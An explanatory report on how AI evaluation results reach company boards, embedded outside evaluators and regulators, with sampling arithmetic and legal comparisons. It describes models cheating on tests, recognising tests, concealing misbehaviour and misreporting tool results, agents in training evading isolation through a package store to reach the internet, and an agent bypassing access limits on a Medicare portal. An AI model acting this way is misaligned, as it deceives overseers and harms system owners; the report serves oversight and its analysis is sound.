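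METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. It also didn't think the model could fully automate AI research. A director would learn more from these conclusions and the reasons for them than from any line in the table.

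An executive asking a safety committee for approval would prefer 11.3 hours. One talking to investors might prefer 270, because investors study time horizons closely and companies have competed for higher ones, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Neither would have to falsify anything. A model told to put one number in a summary might well choose 11.3 because it comes from the standard method, and then nobody would have consciously decided to play the result down.

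A director can't learn from any of the three figures how often the model cheated, which may matter more for the release decision than the length of the tasks it can finish. The figures also depend on how much cheating METR caught, because any it missed counts as success under every rule.

Time horizon estimates were imprecise even without this problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein called such measurements "extremely noisy". A board that concluded from an estimate of 11.3 hours that a model was slightly worse than Opus 4.6 would be reading too much into the difference.

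### When a model recognises a test

A result can reach the board complete and correctly scored and still be misleading. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results show how it behaves in tests but not in ordinary use. Albert Fall's report on Wilson had a similar weakness. He accurately described what he saw, but the afternoon had been arranged for his visit.

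Suppose a board thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a habit of exceeding its instructions, and that a model with this habit would do so in one ordinary task out of ten. If the model behaves in trials as it does in ordinary tasks, forty clean trials would lower the chance of the habit to about 1.5 per cent. But the board could not tell from the clean results alone whether the model recognises nine trials out of ten as tests and always behaves well in those. If it does, the chance of the habit would fall only to about 40 per cent, because the forty trials would provide only about as much evidence as four would have otherwise.

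METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't prove that the model behaved well only because it was being tested, and its frequent cheating suggests that recognising a test didn't always make it behave better. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and shared problems that a more careful model might have hidden. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

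When the number of incidents falls from one model to the next, a board has to ask whether the new model is safer or the tests are catching fewer problems. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Developers can try to measure directly how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran behavioural audits while experimentally suppressing the patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test. If a model behaves much worse with these patterns suppressed, its ordinary test results probably overstate how well it behaves. Unchanged behaviour is some reassurance, though the researchers may not have found all the relevant patterns.

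### Can a model report accurately on its own work?

A model that writes the summary may also have to describe what it did, including tests it failed to run or shortcuts it took. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra included how it described its work to users. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a case study on misrepresenting the results of software tools. These are reasons to check a model's account of its own work, but they don't show how often such accounts are wrong.

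An AI system's findings are easier to check when there is also an automatic record of what happened. In a study of how people use its coding tool, Anthropic had a model classify the work in each session from the transcript, then compared the labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code.

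That is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of mistake. The figure doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the model put in another category, and the records can't show whether the new code was any good. An evaluation team could check its own reports the same way, by comparing a model's claim that it ran forty trials with a log that the model can't edit, but deciding whether three of those trials were dangerous would still take judgement.

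### The case for automated reviewers

Without models, nobody would read most of the transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people, according to Mint. Reading all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would keep more than 400 people busy full time. Without an automated reviewer, people usually read only a small sample, which will miss most rare problems.

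Thoroughness has already proved useful in testing. Anthropic used automated audits to assess thousands of transcripts for Opus 4.6, and METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring with revealing incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the managers in Read's study, a model doesn't risk losing a promotion by passing on bad news. But it may have other biases, and the company that trained it has an interest in the results.

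By the same figures, only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, which gives an automated reviewer a lot of power as a gatekeeper. If the reviewer consistently misjudges one kind of problem, people may never see an example of it.

### Checking a summary against the raw results

A person can check the automated reviewer by reading a random sample of the transcripts it has passed. If she reads 300 and finds no missed problem, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent contain one. In a set of 100,000 transcripts, that could still be nearly 1,000. She would need a clean sample of about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent. At ten minutes each, reading them would take roughly 500 hours, which a dozen people could do in a week.

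Random samples often miss very rare dangers, so testers could also add transcripts with known problems and count how many the reviewer catches. If it catches 45 out of 50, they know roughly how far to trust it on problems of that kind. It might still miss problems of a kind that nobody thought to include.

Whenever a model has changed the test code, staff can check the new version by running an older model through it. If the older model's score changes by more than it usually varies between runs, they have reason to inspect the code changes. Someone who understands the code and didn't ask for the change should approve it, particularly if the model being tested wrote it.

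The scoring rule is best fixed before the runs begin. If another reasonable rule would change the conclusion, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the summary should give both results and the number of attempts affected. Each important claim should link to the supporting transcripts, stored where the model can read but not alter them. A director who doubts a claim can then read the transcripts or ask someone outside the testing team to read them.

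These checks take staff time before a release, when Anthropic's team was using Opus 4.6 to fix its tests in a hurry. A company that wants the checks done despite a deadline probably has to hold the release until they are finished.

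## Can outside evaluators see and publish what the company knows?

Staff who check a model's work answer to the company that wants to release the model. An outside evaluator doesn't, but the company decides what she sees and may also decide what she can publish.

Suppose the company asks an outsider to look into the tester's forty trials, three of which were dangerous. If she gets only the report, she learns only what the board learns. The transcripts would show her the three failures, but she would probably have to talk to the tester to learn that a broken tool might have caused two of them. She would also need time to run the trials again. If the model does something dangerous in 7.5 per cent of trials, forty new trials have a 96 per cent chance of showing it at least once, but ten have only a 54 per cent chance. She would also have to start early enough for a bad result to affect the release.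 Unless she can publish, everyone outside the company still depends on the company's account.

Some tests cost more than evaluators can easily afford. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester said he wanted to know whether models could exploit serious software flaws that nobody had made public. To find out responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

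### Testing a nearly finished model

Companies have usually given outside evaluators a nearly finished model shortly before its release. The evaluators test it on tasks, and the company often quotes their findings in its system card. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days of access before release, some less than a week, and some none.

Testing a finished model can still uncover a serious problem, but by then the company has usually planned a launch date, and the evaluator does not see how training produced the model. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. He told Axios in July 2026 that testing before public release was no longer enough, because "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A model can do damage while the company is still training it or using it internally.

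The Hugging Face break-in that month supports his argument. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the break-in, so no pre-release test would have covered it. OpenAI had started training several such models in May and June. In many of these experiments, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. But the agents found that they could write files into a store of software packages, which they used as a message board, and they also found a way onto the internet.

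Outsiders could have seen those messages only if they had been there during training and had looked in the right place. OpenAI's own engineers had far more access than any evaluator and didn't stop the agents in time. But an outsider who could talk freely to staff might have learned of the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

Some evaluators have long wanted to start earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, has suggested testing a model again when it beats the previous best during training, when it gets a significant update after release, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. Because models may recognise tests, Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

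Apollo Research also argues that an outsider can review a company's confidential training records and publish only the conclusion, which would make the company's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. This works only if readers have good reason to trust the outsider, because they still can't check the records themselves.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private talks both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

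The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would take what they learned to a competitor. Proposed solutions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Both would make evaluations worse. A company researcher is less likely to criticise her managers to an evaluator while a colleague they sent is watching. Apollo argues for outside evaluators partly because one specialist group can use its expertise at several companies, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would make that harder.

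Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, but the companies' replies confirm part of their account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

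Reuters also saw a type of contract that some evaluators already work under, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are normal in the technology business. But information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the main evidence about the model's risks, so how much evaluators can publish depends largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

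Evaluators had also set out their own terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter supporting independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research bars its staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, and it turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

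OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, also from September, overlap with these terms. They include agreeing on scope and access before testing, disclosing methods and conflicts of interest, and leaving assessors in control of their findings. They also give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible when the finding is a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that the company's argument for a release is weak, the delay could keep the public from hearing about it until the model is out. Companies probably find METR's demand for prompt publication hardest to accept in this case.

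A company can also influence a report through the data it gives investigators, even if it vetoes nothing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate how its agents had behaved. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. They could not have found those gaps from a summary alone.

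OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and its comments led METR and Redwood to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The two evaluators stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said they had worried about deterring other companies from calling in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this worry had affected what they chose to write and redact. This may be the best available evidence that evaluators soften reports to protect future access, because it comes from the evaluators themselves.

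### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters reported that their access was roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

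Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Anything except redacted details, and they can challenge redactions publicly | Nobody named yet |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in tier 2 | METR |

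SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access and more freedom to publish after the review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before they had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, simulated attacks, and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

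Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained. In Dye's model of disclosure, a manager can hide a bad result because nobody else knows whether the result exists. If METR objects to a redaction, however, readers at least know that something is missing and that an informed outsider thinks it matters, though they still can't tell whether METR or Anthropic is right.

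The exclusion of model architecture could matter most. Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but some designs could let a model do more of that reasoning in a form people can't read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, the details would be both commercially valuable and highly relevant to risk. METR would probably notice the change in the transcripts but might not be able to explain it publicly.

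METR has already criticised Anthropic and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. One case can't show that criticism never harms an evaluator, but it counts against the strongest form of that worry.

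METR had also seen confidential material before October. For an earlier review, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, and that the reviewers hadn't assessed whether it was right to leave that evidence out. In those reviews, METR depended largely on what Anthropic chose to send. With access to internal systems, its staff should be able to look for documents themselves and find some that nobody had thought to mention.

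In November METR published an assessment of how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The findings worried people in the field, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR could evidently still publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

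On 12 September Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot programme with four organisations. Their tasks differ a good deal, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
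- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will separately test the monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of how well its models follow their developers' intentions.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so its arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

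| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for a risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
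| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic can't block them | OpenAI can't redact them for being unfavourable |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Right to respond | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

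Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. It plans to publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess. This review is a much better basis for judging a model than questioning it for a week shortly before launch, because most of the evidence for the first and third claims is in the company's own records.

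The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose the tester tells Apollo about her broken tool. Apollo can report the problem if the error appears in logs it can read. Otherwise, if OpenAI won't confirm the problem, readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

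Without this rule, an evaluator could easily repeat unchecked office gossip, as Sutskever did in his memo about Altman. Requiring confirmation from any reliable source would also prevent that. When no independent evidence is available, requiring OpenAI's confirmation lets the company decide whether the public hears a complaint about it.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. She thought employees were valuable because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that it expected the relationships to deepen, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

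Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and welcomed OpenAI's voluntary programme, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the terms OpenAI and Apollo have published, because an employee doesn't normally have to notify the company before a serious conversation with a colleague. The shortfall matters less for METR's work on the reinforcement-learning run, where METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and search the transcripts for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

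### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be careful about whom they talked to. On 1 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. AFP reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* that their alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had recently posted on social media about the dangers of AI.

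The Journal reported that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an AI safety organisation that was helping analyse OpenAI's models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* noted at the time that nobody had publicly identified the organisation or the material.

The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They asked the company to make sure its advanced models can still be monitored and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It would not give details, according to Financial Express'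 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also defended its work with outside assessors and said it was finalising contracts with several, which suggests the letter had raised the subject.

OpenAI may well be right about the breach. A company can reasonably dismiss people who send confidential material to outsiders without permission, even if they meant well. Korbak had also written in September that he was glad to be allowed to criticise the company publicly. But outsiders can't read the internal investigation that contains the evidence. The directors could ask for the file, though they would get it from the company whose decision they were checking.

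Whoever is right, other employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can play a part in a dismissal. If they don't know exactly what the three did, they can't be sure what is safe, and the cautious choice is to say nothing. The researchers' September letter had asked for protection from retaliation before the dismissals. An evaluator may depend on an employee's tip as heavily as the Challenger inquiry depended on Allan McDonald's account of the conference call.

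### What governments see

Governments can also test models, and they don't need to win the next contract. The British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have mainly received early access to models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 they published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports gave the public detailed results from someone other than the developer, but both came out after the models went on sale.

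Neither institute can rely on getting the next model, and an evaluator that depends on an invitation can respond to a refusal only by making it public. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026, and that people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review the most advanced systems.

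The American government has more leverage than METR, which can embarrass a company but can't take its models off the market. In June 2026 the government effectively did that to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July.

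The public knows much less about the government's reviews than about METR's. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework for vetting advanced models, with companies submitting them up to 30 days before release. According to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), officials went through a draft in Washington on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it. Participation is voluntary, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Organisations on the left and the right later asked the administration to release the framework, Semafor reported.

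Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how the government tests for cyberattacks could help attackers. But the government could disclose which models qualify, who sees the results and what happens after a bad one without helping attackers. While those rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it cooperated with the government passed a demanding test or only attended a meeting.

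On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary, one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. According to Reuters, it doesn't specify how evaluators should work, what they should see or whether they can publish. OpenAI has presented its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. The text has so little detail that a company with a much weaker programme could probably have made the same claim.

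### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organisations that examine them, which can be a problem even if they don't choose lenient ones. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood's admission about their report on the Hugging Face break-in fits her description.

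Commercial ties can add to the pressure. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before naming it as an assessor, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI's researchers, but a director shouldn't count it as an independent check on them.

Having several evaluators helps much less if they all fear losing access to the same company, because they will tend to hold back in the same cases. Evaluators with secure funding and more than one company to study can more easily risk offending a company, which is another reason to avoid exclusive arrangements.

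### Six people and too much to read

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell thought the comparison worked against the company, because big banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of practice.

He is right about the volume. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. If METR's six people each spent 40 hours a week reading them, at ten minutes per transcript, they would get through 1,440, or 1.4 per cent. If they chose transcripts at random, they would have a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing a problem that appeared in only one transcript, and a 77 per cent chance of seeing a problem that appeared in a hundred.

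They don't have to choose at random, though. Staff can tell them where to look, and a small team can find a lot by picking a narrow target. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Six people can therefore show that a particular safeguard is weak or that a particular argument is wrong, but they can't certify that a whole company is safe. A reader who treats a clean report as a full audit will be too confident.

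### Secrets and hazards

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings out of public reports. A competitor could copy a training method, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. Requiring SecureBio to get approval before publishing is easier to defend as a way to prevent misuse than as a way to protect trade secrets, although a biosecurity group presumably understands the danger at least as well as the company does.

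Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator may also need to hide its test questions from the developer, because a developer that knows the questions could train a model to answer them. Working inside a company may make this harder. An evaluator who writes a new test on the company's laptop, or with an employee watching, has to consider whether the questions will still be secret the next time they are used.

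None of this justifies redacting an unfavourable conclusion, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed in principle not to do that with their closest evaluators. Redaction is harder to judge when the evidence is sensitive and the conclusion makes little sense without it. Even then, the company can give the full version to its board, since directors already have a duty to keep its secrets and may need the redacted material more than anyone else.

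## Who must be told about evaluation results by law?

A company can give its board findings that are too sensitive to publish, but few laws require it to. When a law does require a report, the company usually sends a summary it wrote itself. The main exception is a European code of practice, whose signatories promise to give regulators some of the evaluation transcripts as well.

### Directors and the ice cream case

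OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines how hard their directors must try to stay informed. The leading case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in which Delaware's chief justice, Strine (2019), let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company. Listeria in the company's products had killed three people in 2015.

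The facts come from the shareholder's complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage. Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers saw the results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings don't mention them. The directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. On 19 February 2015, six days after the company learned that Texas officials had also found listeria, the board met and again didn't discuss it. The directors first discussed the problem on 25 February, two days after a recall began.

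To win such a case, a claimant must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for bringing the company's central risks to the board or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Strine summed up the duty to set up a system by saying that the board must "try". Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that managers had regularly briefed them on operations, but the court pointed out that this probably happens at every board meeting of every company.

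These claims usually fail because the board can point to some kind of system, such as a committee or periodic reports. The court asks whether the directors tried to create a system, not how well it worked. Strine cites a bank that had paid $50 million in fines, but whose directors escaped liability because they had put compliance procedures in place. In another case, the claim against the directors failed even though managers had deliberately kept information from the board's audit committee.

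This is fair to the directors, since people who have been deceived haven't acted in bad faith. But it gives a board little legal reason to improve a weak system. Suppose an AI company's safety committee receives a quarterly slide that shows a green square but leaves out the tester's three dangerous trials. The directors would probably be safe from a claim of this kind unless they had noticed the omission and ignored it.

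A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must also show that the board couldn't decide impartially whether to sue. For the claims against Blue Bell's chief executive, Paul Kruse, and another manager, the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the 15 votes. The lower court counted seven, and the Supreme Court added the vote of a former finance chief who owed his career to the Kruse family. After the outbreak, the board voted to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, both of which Kruse held, but it reversed its decision after he threatened to resign as chief executive. Where power is this concentrated, the duty to inform the directors may achieve little even when managers obey it.

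In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same test to Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. She let the main claim proceed. On the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the company's internal safety reviews went no higher than management. She also accepted that the directors might have ignored the warning from the first crash. They later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

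Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream, so its directors could hardly argue that food safety wasn't central to its business. A company that mainly sells access to AI models would have similar trouble arguing this about the dangers of its models. The argument might be easier for a company such as Google, which sells many other things.

### What the European code requires for boards

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

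The code requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether its processes for finding and controlling systemic risks are adequate. The company must report the results to its board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The code requires more than Delaware law does, because someone must check whether the processes work, and the duty applies before anyone has been hurt.

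But the board is entitled to an assessment of the testing process, not the test results. Directors might learn that the company's trial procedures are sound without learning that three of forty trials were dangerous. The company also chooses who makes the assessment. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers were commissioning checks of their governance or of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Developers mostly paid outsiders to test specific abilities of individual models.

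### What regulators receive

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The table compares both laws with the European rules.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
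| Starts | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Account of tests or safety measures | A report to the regulator, with sample transcripts | Summaries | Published safety protocols |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

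California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it would have to involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

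A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. This fills an important gap, since the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. The summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't get them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

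These provisions don't give the state the tester's transcripts. If her company described three dangerous trials out of forty as "no significant problems", it might break SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A manager who sincerely blamed a broken tool for two of those trials would have a plausible defence, and the state would need the transcripts to test it.

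SB 53 also penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promises directors a full report before each release, releasing a model without giving them one breaches state law. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that many are already vague. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

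Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Outsiders may not know which companies have the most extensive duties. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only one, OpenAI, from public information, though there are probably more by now.

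Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. These would add much more if auditors could compare the company's summaries with the transcripts, which California's officials can't do with the documents SB 53 gives them. Federal law could override both state laws. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

The European code comes closest to giving a regulator raw results. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory must also include any other samples that materially affect how the risk should be understood, and the AI Office can ask for more.

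If the tester's company sent five of her forty transcripts, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the three dangerous ones would be only 34 per cent. Under the rule about samples that affect the assessment, the company should send all three anyway, but its own staff decide which ones qualify. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask for all forty. Under the AI Act it can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't depend entirely on the company's selection.

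### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site denied it access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and retrieved non-public files. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

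OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least four weeks before telling Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found in a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

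In the email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", explained that a model had used it to read parts of internal files and create a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing. The term "security vulnerability" could suggest that OpenAI was helpfully pointing out a flaw, but a careful reader would have understood that there had been a break-in. The delay and the choice of address are therefore easier to criticise than the content.

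The Australian government was then slow to act as well. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after speaking to Sam Altman. He complained that the company had taken "way too long", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

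OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the incident, because without its review Australia might never have known. The government's systems had missed the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why. The review explains why nearly eight weeks could pass before OpenAI recorded the incident, but not the four weeks that followed.

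SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline probably wouldn't have helped. It applies to what the law calls critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An agent that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Reading some health statistics almost certainly doesn't meet that standard. Even if it did, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the website's owner.

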